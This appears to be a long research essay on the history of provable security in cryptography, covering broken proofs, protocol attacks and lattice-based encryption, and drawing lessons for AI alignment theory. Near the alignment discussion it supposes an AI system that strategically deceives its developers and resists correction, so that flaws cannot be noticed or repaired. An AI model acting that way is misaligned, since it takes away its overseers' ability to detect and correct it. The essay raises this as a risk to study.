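Here q is the number of messages the forger has seen, m is the number of blocks in each, and n is now the number of bits in a block. For a billion one-kilobyte messages under AES, q ≈ 2³⁰ and m = 64, so the second term is 2⁻⁵⁵. The older cipher DES has 64-bit blocks, so the same messages make the term larger than 1, and the proof guarantees nothing. The scheme itself is also weak near this scale. As Bellare notes, Preneel and van Oorschot had an attack that works after about 2^(n/2) messages, or roughly four billion for DES.

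### From theory to products

CBC-MAC gives little support to the claim that theory comes first. Banks had a standard for it in the 1980s, and Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway proved it secure only in 1994. Their theorem showed how long people could safely keep using one key.

For more than a decade, provable security had almost no effect on products. Bellare called its practical impact up to then disappointingly small. The proven schemes were slow, and theorists ignored the block ciphers that practitioners used every day. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) describes theorists and practitioners as attending separate conferences, with neither group thinking the other has much to say.

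Rogaway and Bellare left MIT for IBM, where Rogaway expected to spend two or three years bringing theory to people who lacked it. He found that practice was in many ways far ahead of theory. His colleagues kept asking about Kerberos, a login system built at MIT without help from MIT's cryptographers, and nobody could tell him exactly what problem it solved. He and Bellare gave a definition and proofs for a simpler version of the problem, in which two parties who share a key want to confirm each other's identity, but the idea took years to catch on.

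HMAC is a better example of theory leading practice. It also produces tags for messages, but uses a hash function instead of a cipher. The obvious method is to hash the secret key followed by the message. Many hash functions read their input piece by piece and output their final internal state, so an attacker who sees the tag can carry on from there and compute a valid tag for a longer message without the key. HMAC hashes twice, with two keys K₁ and K₂ derived from the secret key:

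tag = H(K₂, H(K₁, message))

Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk published HMAC in 1996 with a proof that any forger would have to break one of two stated properties of the hash function. They also wrote its internet specification, which appeared in 1997. Programmers could build HMAC from hash functions they already had, and its second hash adds very little computation on a long message. In 2004 Rogaway told his readers that HMAC was in their web browsers.

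In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages protected by a widely used RSA standard by sending altered versions to a server and observing its responses. RSA's standard-setters switched to OAEP, a scheme by Bellare and Rogaway that resists this attack. Bellare says that he and Rogaway had not thought of the attack when they designed OAEP, and that its security proof was part of the reason for the switch. Other researchers later found a gap in the proof and repaired it for RSA.

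Engineers' habits changed most clearly with TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. With earlier versions, researchers mostly found attacks after release, and engineers then patched the protocol. The working group for TLS 1.3, which came out in 2018, encouraged researchers to analyse its drafts before release. Some researchers wrote proofs by reduction, and others used automated tools that treat encryption as unbreakable and search through the messages an attacker could send, replay or combine.

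In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used one of these tools, Tamarin, to analyze a planned feature that let users prove their identity late in a resumed connection. They found that a malicious server could forward a user's proof of identity to an honest server and pose as that user there. The working group changed the design before release. But in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that a device could be tricked into accepting its own messages as coming from a partner with whom it shares a key, a case that earlier proofs had left out.

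### What definitions and proofs each contributed

TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also detects tampering. Practitioners had wanted both properties for decades, and assumed they could get them by combining a secure encryption scheme with a secure method for making authentication tags. But some ways of combining them are insecure. According to Rogaway, nobody defined what the combination should achieve until about 2000, mainly because nobody had noticed that it needed a definition.

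Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency proposed its own scheme, dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another group also broke it immediately. He credits the definition, because an attacker who knows exactly what she may do and what counts as winning can look for a strategy that fits. In his experience, the first person to define a complicated goal usually then breaks all the existing protocols for it with little effort.

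Definitions also let cryptographers compare schemes. Bellare compared OAEP with two other schemes designed to meet the same strong definition, in which the adversary can have other messages decrypted. One needs weaker assumptions than OAEP but is many orders of magnitude slower than any practical scheme. The other avoids OAEP's idealised hash function but relies on a newer and less studied hardness assumption. He could not say whether OAEP or the newer scheme is safer, but anyone choosing between them can see which assumptions each one relies on.

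Koblitz and Menezes, two of the field's best-known critics, accept in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that proofs also force designers to be precise and that, by ruling out whole categories of attack, proofs let testers concentrate on the rest. An obstacle in a proof can point to a real weakness. Without a proof, users of CBC-MAC could not have known that a billion messages were safe with AES.

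Rogaway thinks definitions changed cryptography more than proofs or algorithms did, and Bellare calls the definition probably the central step. Both built their reputations partly on writing definitions, and the story of dual counter mode is Rogaway's account of his own success. But the history of Rabin's scheme supports their view. The scheme had a correct proof but could not hide a yes-or-no answer, and Goldwasser and Micali could explain why after asking what encryption was for.

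Proofs helped decide which definitions to keep. The standard definition of a secure block cipher lets the adversary see the encryption of any block she chooses, which is unrealistic in most uses. Rogaway defends it because ciphers such as AES seem to meet it and it leads to simple schemes with proofs. Definitions also went through several versions. Charles Rackoff found that one of Bellare and Rogaway's definitions for distributing keys was too weak for some applications, and they corrected it. Cryptographers also believed for years that encryption with a shared key had to be random. Rogaway and others then reformulated it to use a counter that never repeats, which programmers get right more often than randomness.

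If cryptography owes more to its definitions than to its proofs, alignment theorists should worry more about finding the right definitions than about proving theorems. Cryptographers had an advantage in finding theirs, since people had wanted secret messages for thousands of years and could recognise a failure. Rogaway recommends looking for definitions where practitioners already have a problem that theory has not reached, because practitioners are unlikely to be working on a pointless problem.

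The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long worked on alignment theory. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* argues that specifying what makes an AI system "friendly" seems much harder than specifying security, because it requires a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at.

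## Proven schemes that were broken

A security proof covers a scheme as specified, against the attacks its security definition allows. It also depends on some problem being hard and on the proof being correct. Attackers have broken proven schemes at each of these points.

### Attacks outside the definition

Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt messages in his squaring scheme can also factor n. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker can break the scheme if she can get the key's owner, Alice, to decrypt something for her. The attacker squares a random number and sends Alice the remainder on division by n, as though it were an encrypted message. Alice's software decrypts it to one of the four possible square roots, which is unreadable as text, and returns that root in an error message. Half the time, the root gives the attacker the factors of n, and she can then read everything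 anyone sends to Alice.

These are the steps of Rabin's proof, with Alice in place of the hypothetical program that takes square roots. Anyone who can get Alice to answer can use his reduction to factor n.

Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme meets their definition of secrecy but is vulnerable to it. In the previous section's example, Bob sent 602 to encrypt a 1. If an attacker multiplies that by 4, she gets 2,408, which encrypts the same bit because 4 is a square. She sends 2,408 to Alice for decryption, and if she can learn the result, she knows Bob's bit. Later definitions therefore let the adversary have any ciphertext decrypted except the one she is trying to read. Goldreich (2006) recalls in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that people once thought attacks this powerful were contrived, but that they turned out to harm real systems.

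A definition can also become too weak when people find new uses for a scheme. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can sign a new message without the private key. A scheme can meet this definition and still let Bob make his own key under which Alice's existing signature is also valid. In 1984 nobody had a reason to claim someone else's signature, but in an online lottery where players sign their numbers, Bob could use such a key to collect Alice's prize. Koblitz and Menezes describe a 2015 attack of this type on a draft protocol from Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but the developers fixed the protocol before releasing it.

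### What real systems give away

People use SSH mainly to log in to remote computers. Stebila (2014) explains in *Provable security of advanced properties of TLS and SSH* that it should confirm who is at each end and keep the traffic secret and unaltered. In 2002, Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a weakness in how SSH encrypted its packets, proposed several repaired versions, and proved them secure. In their model, the adversary submits a complete packet and learns only whether the receiver accepts it.

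Real packets arrive in pieces. Each one starts with its own length in encrypted form, and the receiver has to decrypt that length to know how many bytes to wait for before checking for tampering. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson showed how to exploit this. The attacker sends an encrypted block that she wants to read as the start of a new packet, then adds one byte at a time until the receiver has as many bytes as it was waiting for, finds that the packet is invalid, and closes the connection. By counting the bytes she sent, she learns the length the receiver decrypted, and from that she can work out 32 bits of the original message. The attack succeeded about once in 260,000 attempts against a popular version of SSH, and the same approach works against one of the versions that the 2002 proof covered.

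Computers also leak information through the time they take and the power they use, and side-channel attacks exploit these leaks. Alice's private exponent in the small RSA example was 2,753, which is 101011000001 in binary. A simple program goes through the digits after the leading 1, squaring once for each digit and doing an extra multiplication for each 1. If squarings and multiplications use different amounts of power, someone who measures the power use of Alice's smart card can read off her private key.

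One remedy is to add a dummy multiplication for every 0 in the key, so that all digits look alike. Koblitz and Menezes explain how this can help a different attacker, who disturbs the card during a multiplication. If the answer is still correct, the multiplication was a dummy and the digit is 0. Some theorists have proved schemes secure assuming that side channels reveal no more than, say, half of the key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can check this assumption for a real device, and they think there is no hope of finding a formal model that covers every side channel.

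Sometimes a proof covers a slightly different protocol from the one that products use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they can agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, while their owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this procedure in 2009. In his version the six digits depend on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol they depend only on the first. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attacker who sits between the devices and changes the second coordinates to zero. The six-digit numbers still match, and one time in four both devices end up with a key of 0, which the attacker knows. The attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

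### Mistakes in proofs and assumptions

OAEP, the scheme that RSA's standard-setters adopted after Bleichenbacher's attack, had a mistake in its proof. The scheme mixes the message with a random number to produce two blocks, then applies RSA, or any other one-way function that the key's owner can reverse, to the pair. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP in 1994, and people took their proof to mean that it resists chosen-ciphertext attacks with any such function.

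In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that this does not follow. He imagined a one-way function that leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without knowing their values. With this function, an attacker could turn Bob's ciphertext into a valid encryption of a slightly different message, have it decrypted, and undo the change. RSA does not behave like this function. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues proved that anyone who can recover s from an RSA ciphertext can recover t as well, which gave OAEP with RSA a valid proof, though a looser one.

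The mistake went unnoticed for seven years and did no known damage. The practical attack on OAEP, which James Manger published also in 2001, was unrelated to Shoup's discovery. Manger used error messages or response times to learn at which step a server had rejected an altered ciphertext, and could work out the message from a series of such responses. Neither the original proof nor the repaired one included this information.

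OCB2 is a fast method of authenticated encryption that Rogaway published in 2004 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted in 2009. It combines most blocks of a message with a secret mask both before and after encrypting them, but masks the last block only before. Rogaway's proof used a theorem that holds only if an attacker can never get the same mask used both ways, and OCB2 does not always prevent this. The mistake went unnoticed for fourteen years, until Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found in 2018 that an attacker who sees the encryption of one message of her choice can forge another. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading messages.

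Koblitz and Menezes list mistakes in ten notable security proofs, all for schemes of practical importance. Other researchers took between two and eleven years to publish the mistakes. Seven of the proofs had appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish and the custom of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

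A correct proof also gives no assurance of security if the problem it relies on turns out to be easy. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme whose designers chose key sizes to give 128 bits of security, but others recovered the keys in a few seconds. Problems that cryptographers invent for a single proof are risky because few people have a reason to attack them. Solving one may discredit the proof without breaking the scheme, and the designers can then write a new proof based on a slightly different problem.

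### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Koblitz and Menezes had started this criticism with an article arguing that the "theorem-proof paradigm of theoretical mathematics is often of limited relevance" to cryptography. They also think the term "provable security" is misleading, because an outsider may expect a proven scheme to be as certain as Pythagoras's theorem, and an expert may stop looking for flaws. They prefer the word "argument", because people expect to question an argument.

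Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, called their claims "utterly wrong". He argued that designers can trust rules of thumb in surroundings they know well, but an attacker deliberately creates conditions they did not foresee, so "the intuition that really counts is the one of the adversary". When a scheme with a correct proof fails, he blames the definition. For example, some texts required only that an attacker be unable to find the secret key. A scheme can meet that requirement by ignoring the key and sending every message unencrypted. He thinks mistakes in proofs are a reason to take more care, as in any other science.

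The two sides agree on more than it seems. Goldreich also finds "provable security" an inappropriate term, and Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs are useful. Goldreich is right that Rabin's proof was not at fault for what the definition left out. But a company choosing a scheme cannot tell from a correct proof whether the definition leaves something out. If failures of this kind count only against the definition, the method's record will always look good. Goldreich also claims that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and proofs. This is the comparison that matters, and his claim is plausible, but he gives no count.

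Many proofs, including the one for OAEP, take the shortcut of treating a hash function's outputs as completely random. Goldreich wants cryptographers to stop treating such proofs as evidence of security, because some schemes are secure under this assumption but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes replied that all the known examples were contrived.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a much less contrived example. They attacked a widely studied method for proving that a computer has carried out a calculation correctly, and showed how to produce proofs of false results that the method would accept. *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)*, a blog post about recent results in this area, warns that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. Goldreich's caution about such models has held up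 better.

### The same dispute about alignment

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) cited cryptography as a field that started with informal stories and ended up with exact definitions. Wei Dai asked in the comments why the comparison didn't make Christiano a lot more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Christiano said he wasn't sure and might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He then gave two tentative reasons for his view.

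He thought that theorists can usually name the attacks a proof leaves open, and that he could do this himself for almost any system with a security proof, as a layperson with a background in theory. He also thought that real systems fail mostly because people don't prioritize security. He suggested SSH as a test and guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in its proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

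The history of TLS gives him some support. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the encryption in TLS 1.0 was secure, in a model that left out the padding that fills the last block of a message. Two years later, researchers recovered parts of messages by measuring how servers reacted to bad padding. TLS 1.1 removed most of the difference in timing, and people thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure, but warned that their proof might not apply if a server revealed why it had rejected a message. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan attacked it using the remaining difference in timing, which was the kind of weakness the 2011 paper had warned about.

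Mistakes in proofs are harder for Christiano to explain. Someone looking for attacks that OCB2's proof left open would have had no reason to try forgery, because the proof supposedly ruled it out. The gap between Lindell's version of Bluetooth and the real one was simple in hindsight, but it took nine years to find. These look like the subtle and surprising cases that Christiano said might change his mind.

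His other reason was that alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary, which may work differently from keeping one out. Elsewhere in the comments he compared egregious misalignment to a computer that starts recording its user's keystrokes after unzipping a malicious file. That may happen if programmers take no precautions, but he felt they should be able to prevent it by writing the code properly. Another commenter objected that nobody can yet even outline code that would prevent the corresponding failure in AI.

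If developers avoid creating an adversary, a guarantee with a few holes may be good enough, since nobody will be searching for the holes. But they would need a way to know they had succeeded. If they rely on a proof or argument that they have not created an adversary, and it contains a mistake like the one in OCB2's proof, they may have an adversary and no defences against it.

Dai also asked whether Christiano would want alignment proofs similar to security proofs. Christiano said he would want proofs of the key properties that can be proved, along with many experiments. For example, developers could change the training procedure in the ways that seem most harmful but still fit the safety argument, then test the resulting system.

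Luke Muehlhauser had taken a similar view of proofs in a 2013 post for MIRI. He wrote that nobody can be certain that a specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that a proof about it contains no errors, but that proofs can still add confidence and complement testing. He added that a friendly AI "definitely won't work" if its makers do not prove it correct. Cryptography doesn't support this last claim, since banks relied on CBC-MAC for years before anyone proved it secure.

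Muehlhauser's stronger claim makes more sense if a single failure could be final. He called a self-improving AI a "world-critical system", whereas cryptographers could tolerate finding many of their mistakes through attacks. After the attacks on SSH, developers changed how it encrypts packets, and Paterson and Watson proved a version secure in a model where messages arrive in pieces. ISO moved to withdraw OCB2. TLS went through several rounds of proof, attack and repair before version 1.3 dropped the troublesome encryption mode in 2018, and people kept shopping and banking online throughout.

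This kind of repair requires someone to notice the failure and still be able to fix it. An AI system that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction could prevent both. Developers can still learn from failures in weaker systems that do limited harm, but a more capable system may exploit a flaw that the weaker ones never used.

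## Lattice cryptography: from worst-case hardness to a standard

Engineers repaired SSH and TLS without replacing the underlying mathematical problems. A large quantum computer would force them to replace those problems, because it could solve the ones behind both RSA and elliptic curves. Companies are therefore moving to encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices also matter to the argument from cryptography because their theory is worst-case in the technical sense, meaning theorists have proved that breaking randomly chosen keys is at least as hard as solving the hardest cases of a lattice problem.

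### A hard problem with easy keys

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for all its inputs could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Few theorists believe such an algorithm exists.

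Some lists are easy, though, such as 2, 5, 9, 20, where each number is larger than the sum of those before it. If the total is 31, it must include the 20, because the other three add up to only 16. That leaves 11, which must include the 9, and the remaining 2 is the first number.

Alice keeps this list private and disguises it by multiplying each number by 17 and taking the remainder on division by 41, which gives the public list 34, 3, 30, 12. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, Bob adds the first, third and fourth numbers and sends 76. Alice multiplies 76 by 29, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again takes the remainder on division by 41, which is 31. She can then read off the bits as above.

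Every public list in this system is an easy list in disguise, although an eavesdropper seems to face an NP-hard problem. In 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to remove the disguise. The worst knapsack lists remained as hard as before, but Alice never used them. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the break as a traumatic experience for the young field.

In *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems*, Ajtai (1998) pointed out that users cannot know which keys are the hardest to break. He also noted that some worst-case problems have been studied for hundreds of years, but random instances for only a few decades. He wanted a random problem that was provably as hard as the worst case of a well-studied one.

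### Random self-reduction

For some problems, a random instance is automatically about as hard as any other. In the key exchange from an earlier section, Alice picked the exponent 6 and sent 8, the remainder of 5⁶ on division by 23. Recovering the 6 from the 8 is an example of the discrete logarithm problem. Suppose Eve has a program that recovers the exponent for only two of the 22 possible numbers, and 8 is not one of them. She can still use it:

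1. She picks a random exponent, say 9, and computes 5⁹, which leaves remainder 11.
2. She multiplies 8 by 11 and gets remainder 19. This is the remainder of 5 to the power 6 + 9.
3. She gives 19 to the program. If this is one of the numbers it can handle, it returns 15.
4. She subtracts 9 and gets Alice's exponent, 6.

Because Eve picks her exponent at random, the number she gives the program is equally likely to be any of the 22, whatever Alice sent. Each attempt therefore has a one in eleven chance of working, and Eve can check the result by raising 5 to that power. Theorists call this a random self-reduction, and it implies that if any exponent is hard to recover with this prime, nearly all are. Cryptographers have also used the idea against backdoors hidden in learned models, as a later section explains.

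A random self-reduction does not show that a problem is hard. Chatterjee and colleagues credit the cryptographer Dan Bernstein with the example of discrete logarithms in number systems called fields of characteristic two. This problem has a random self-reduction, but researchers have broken it, so its average and worst cases are now equally weak.

### Ajtai's theorem

A lattice is the set of all points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of n vectors in n-dimensional space. These vectors, none of which can be a combination of the others, are a basis of the lattice. Every lattice in two or more dimensions has many bases, and its short vectors are not obvious from most of them. For example, (26, 3) and (11, 1) are a basis of a lattice in which (1, 2), which equals 3 × (26, 3) − 7 × (11, 1), is a shortest nonzero vector. There is a quick method for finding such a vector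 in two dimensions, but nobody has published one for several hundred dimensions.

The approximate shortest vector problem asks for a nonzero lattice vector at most γ times as long as the shortest one. For γ = 1, Ajtai proved that the problem is NP-hard, in a slightly weaker sense that lets the reduction make random choices. If γ may grow exponentially with the lattice's dimension n, the LLL algorithm of 1982 solves the problem efficiently. Cryptographers use the range in between, where γ is a fixed power of n. Regev's *The Learning with Errors Problem* reports that researchers do not believe the problem is NP-hard in this range, but that the best known algorithms take exponential time and quantum computers do not seem to help.

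*Lattice-based Cryptography* notes that before 1996, cryptographers used lattices only to break ciphers. That year, Ajtai showed how to build cryptography from them. His problem starts with m lists, each of n random whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. The task is to find small whole numbers h₁, …, h_m, not all zero, such that adding h₁ times the first list, h₂ times the second and so on gives a multiple of q in every position. Ordinary algebra finds solutions easily, but they are usually large. The solutions form a lattice, so the task is to find a short vector in a random lattice.

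Ajtai proved that if an efficient program can do this half the time, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly shortest basis for every n-dimensional lattice. "Nearly" means that its longest vector is within a fixed power of n of the best possible. In outline, the proof takes n independent vectors from any lattice and uses the program to find shorter ones:

1. Build a large box whose edges are lattice vectors, and cut each edge into q equal parts, so that the box splits into qⁿ small cells.
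2. Pick m random lattice points in the box. For each one, write down the position of its cell as a list of n numbers from 0 to q − 1.
3. Give the lists to the program, which returns small numbers h₁, …, h_m. Because the combined positions are multiples of q, the same combination of the cells' corners is a whole number of box edges, and therefore a lattice point.
4. Subtract this point from the same combination of the m lattice points. The result is also a lattice point, and it is short, because it consists only of the small distances between the points and the corners of their cells.

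Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors. The method works for every lattice because, if the box is large enough, the lists in step 2 are almost perfectly random. A program that does well on random lists will therefore also do well on lists from an especially hard lattice.

This rules out what happened to the knapsack system, as long as some lattices are hard. However, it requires larger lattices, because a random lattice of about n log n dimensions is guaranteed to be only as hard as lattices in n dimensions.

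### A cipher too large to use

Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork designed a public-key system with a worst-case proof in 1997. Alice's private key is a vector that determines a stack of parallel, evenly spaced sheets in n-dimensional space. Her public key is a long list of points close to the sheets. To send a 1, Bob adds up a random selection of these points and shifts the result back into an agreed box, which gives another point close to a sheet. To send a 0, he picks a random point in the box. Alice knows where the sheets are, so she can usually tell which bit he sent. Anyone else who could tell would be able to find the shortest vector in any lattice where it is much shorter than every vector not parallel to it.

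Nguyen and Stern, in *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem*, called the theory a masterpiece but attacked the system with LLL. They looked for small combinations of the public points that nearly cancel out. Enough of these combinations reveal which sheet each point belongs to, and ordinary algebra then gives the private key. Recovering a key took less than four hours with n = 8. With n = 32, they estimated that the main step would take under 100 days on one computer. At that size, the public key takes up 20 megabytes and each bit of the message becomes 6,144 bits of ciphertext. They concluded that the system was "hardly practical even with marginal security".

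The attack is consistent with the proof, since lattice problems in 32 dimensions are not hard. But the proof did not show how large n had to be, and the attack showed that an n large enough to be safe would make the system useless.

Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman presented NTRU in 1996. It uses lattices with a repeating structure, which makes it fast and keeps its keys small. NTRU had no proof linking it to worst-case lattice problems. Theorists routinely disparaged it for that reason, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, but standards bodies adopted it.

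### Learning with errors

In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a simpler problem called learning with errors. In a small example, the secret is a pair of numbers (s₁, s₂), and all arithmetic uses remainders on division by 13. Alice publishes three equations, each of which is off by 1 in one direction or the other:

- 2s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 3
- 4s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 0
- 6s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 12

The secret is (3, 5). In the first equation, 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 2, but Alice published 3.

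School algebra would find the secret from two equations if they had no errors, but the errors lead it to a wrong answer. Doubling the first equation gives 4s₁ + s₂ ≈ 6, and subtracting that from the second gives 2s₂ ≈ −6, which is the same as 7 modulo 13. This suggests that s₂ = 10, since 20 leaves remainder 7, but the correct value is 5, because the two errors of 1 have combined into an error of 3. Eve can still find the secret by trying all 169 possible pairs, because only (3, 5) is off by exactly 1 in every equation. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many possibilities to try, and the errors grow so large during elimination that they hide the answer.

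These equations can also serve as a public key. To send a 0, Bob adds up a random selection of them. If he picks the first and third, he gets 8s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 2. To send a 1, he also adds 6, about half of 13, to the right-hand side, which makes it 8. Alice puts her secret into the left-hand side and gets 8 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 39, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 13. She reads a right-hand side of 2 as a 0 because it is close to 0, and 8 as a 1 because it is closer to 6.

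Learning with errors also has a random self-reduction. Anyone can turn equations with the secret (3, 5) into equations with the secret (3 + t₁, 5 + t₂) by adding the right multiples of t₁ and t₂ to the right-hand sides. So a program that works for a reasonable fraction of secrets can be made to work for all.

### Regev's reduction

Regev also proved that an efficient algorithm for solving the learning with errors problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. His proof alternates between classical and quantum steps.

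In the ordinary step, the program helps find the lattice point nearest to a point x that is fairly close to the lattice. This requires random vectors from the dual lattice, which contains every vector whose product with each lattice vector is a whole number. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives the product. Regev's survey illustrates the step with the lattice of all whole-number points, which is its own dual.

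Suppose x = (3.05, 5.02) and the random dual vector is (15, 7). Their product is 15 × 3.05 + 7 × 5.02 = 80.89, which rounds to 81. Dividing by 13 leaves remainder 3 for 81 and remainders (2, 7) for (15, 7), which gives the first equation above, 2s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 3. More dual vectors give more equations, and the program solves them to find the nearest lattice point, (3, 5). Rounding x would also find it here, but rounding fails for most lattices in many dimensions. The error in each equation is the product of the dual vector and the gap between x and the lattice point, so shorter dual vectors allow a larger gap.

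The quantum step produces those shorter dual vectors. An ordinary computer seems unable to use a nearest-point finder for this, because it has to make the finder's input by starting at a lattice point and moving slightly away, so the finder returns a point it already knows. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of all pairs of a lattice point and a nearby point, then use the finder to erase the lattice points from its memory. This leaves a wave pattern that repeats across the lattice. A quantum Fourier transform, which picks out the frequencies in a repeating pattern, turns it into a random dual vector.

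The proof starts with long dual vectors, which are easy to make. Each round shortens them by a factor of about 1.4, so the next round can deal with points farther from the lattice. After a moderate number of rounds, the vectors are short enough to solve the worst-case problem.

Because of the quantum step, the proof requires lattice problems to be hard even for quantum computers. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) gave a proof without that step, but only for lattices of much smaller dimension.

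### Shor's algorithm and the new standard

Lattice encryption might have remained a specialist subject without Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm, which factors a number by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, it could use the powers of 7, whose remainders on division by 15 repeat in the cycle 7, 4, 13, 1. The period is 4, so the power halfway through is 7². Its remainder is 4, and the factors are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, listing powers would take far too long, but a quantum Fourier transform finds the period efficiently. The same method solves discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. Nobody has found a similar pattern that would reveal short lattice vectors.

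No existing quantum computer can do this for real keys. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote in *2025年のポスト量子インターネットの現状* (2025) that 15 was the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating. But it reported that Craig Gidney had cut the estimated size of a machine that could break a 2,048-bit RSA key from about 20 million qubits (quantum bits) to under a million. An attacker can record messages today and decrypt them once such a machine exists.

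Regev's own scheme was too bulky to replace RSA, since its public key grows with the square of n. Researchers made it smaller by borrowing NTRU's idea of repeating structure. For example, an equation with coefficients (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) can be followed by one with (a₂, a₃, a₄, −a₁), and so on. Four equations then need only four coefficients instead of sixteen. However, the proof then covers only lattices with the same repeating structure, and problems on these may be easier to solve than problems on lattices in general. Langlois and Stehlé, in *Worst-case to average-case reductions for module lattices*, acknowledged this risk and proved a reduction for a version with less structure.

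Kyber, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, uses this version. At its middle security level, it has 768 unknowns, works with remainders on division by 3,329, and uses errors between −2 and 2. The structure reduces the number of coefficients needed for its equations from 589,824 to 2,304. Kyber generates these from a short random seed, so the public key is only 1,184 bytes.

In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. Attackers broke several of the candidates during the competition. NIST chose Kyber in 2022, citing its speed and the strong body of lattice results behind it. It published the scheme under the name ML-KEM in the standard FIPS 203 in August 2024, nineteen years after Regev's paper and twenty-eight after Ajtai's.

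Browsers and large web companies adopted it quickly. The share of human web traffic with post-quantum encryption rose from 29% to about half in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures reported by InfoQ (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* gives a share of 73% for browser connections started by people in December 2026. The share is lower when bots are included. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives 57.3% of all requests for the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier.

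All of these figures describe traffic through Cloudflare's network, where the company has turned on the new key exchange for every website. Only 18% of the servers behind those websites support it themselves.

### How much the theorem contributed

Chatterjee and colleagues calculated what Regev's theorem guarantees for a version of his scheme with n = 1,024 and a target of 128 bits of security. The reduction is so loose that it turns an attack taking T steps into a lattice algorithm taking about 2⁵⁰⁴ × T steps. The fastest known quantum algorithm for short vectors of this dimension takes about 2²⁹³ steps. The theorem therefore shows only that an attack takes at least 2⁻²¹¹ steps, which is less than one step and so rules out no attack. Koblitz and Menezes add that nobody has seriously studied how hard the lattice problem is at the approximation factors that matter here.

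Kyber does not meet the theorem's conditions. With 768 unknowns, Regev's proof needs errors with a standard deviation of about 22, but Kyber's errors never exceed 2. Its designers chose its parameter sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need, and most of those attacks use improved relatives of LLL. Cryptographers have since worked out sizes at which the reduction would give a real guarantee, but those sizes are much larger than the ones in use.

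Defenders of the theorem reply that it is meant to show that the design has no structural flaw. Chris Peikert, a leading lattice researcher, wrote that worst-case reductions prevent the unexpected weaknesses that attackers have often found in schemes without them. On this view, the knapsack system failed because its keys were easy instances of a hard problem, and Regev's theorem shows that random equations with large enough errors do not have this weakness. The choice of exact key size is then left to people who study attacks.

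An example in Regev's survey supports them. Suppose a designer generates a block of n equations by repeatedly moving the first coefficient to the end without changing its sign. If an attacker adds up the equations, every unknown has the same coefficient, which leaves one equation whose only unknown is the sum of the secret numbers. She can then tell real equations from random numbers by trying every value of that sum. The proof works for the version with the sign change, where this attack fails. NTRU has no sign change and avoids the weakness by other means.

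The theorem also gave a warning about small errors. In the example with 13, each equation is off by exactly 1, so the square of the difference between its two sides is exactly 1:

(3 − 2s₁ − 7s₂)² = 1

Multiplying this out gives an exact equation in s₁, s₂, s₁², s₁s₂ and s₂². An attacker with five suitable equations can treat these terms as five separate unknowns and solve for them. In 2011 Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge used this idea to attack learning with errors whenever the errors are smaller than about √n, close to the minimum that Regev's proof had required six years earlier. Kyber's designers could use errors well below this minimum, where the proof doesn't apply, because they understood the attack. The basic attack would need more than a trillion equations, and Kyber's public key supplies only 768.

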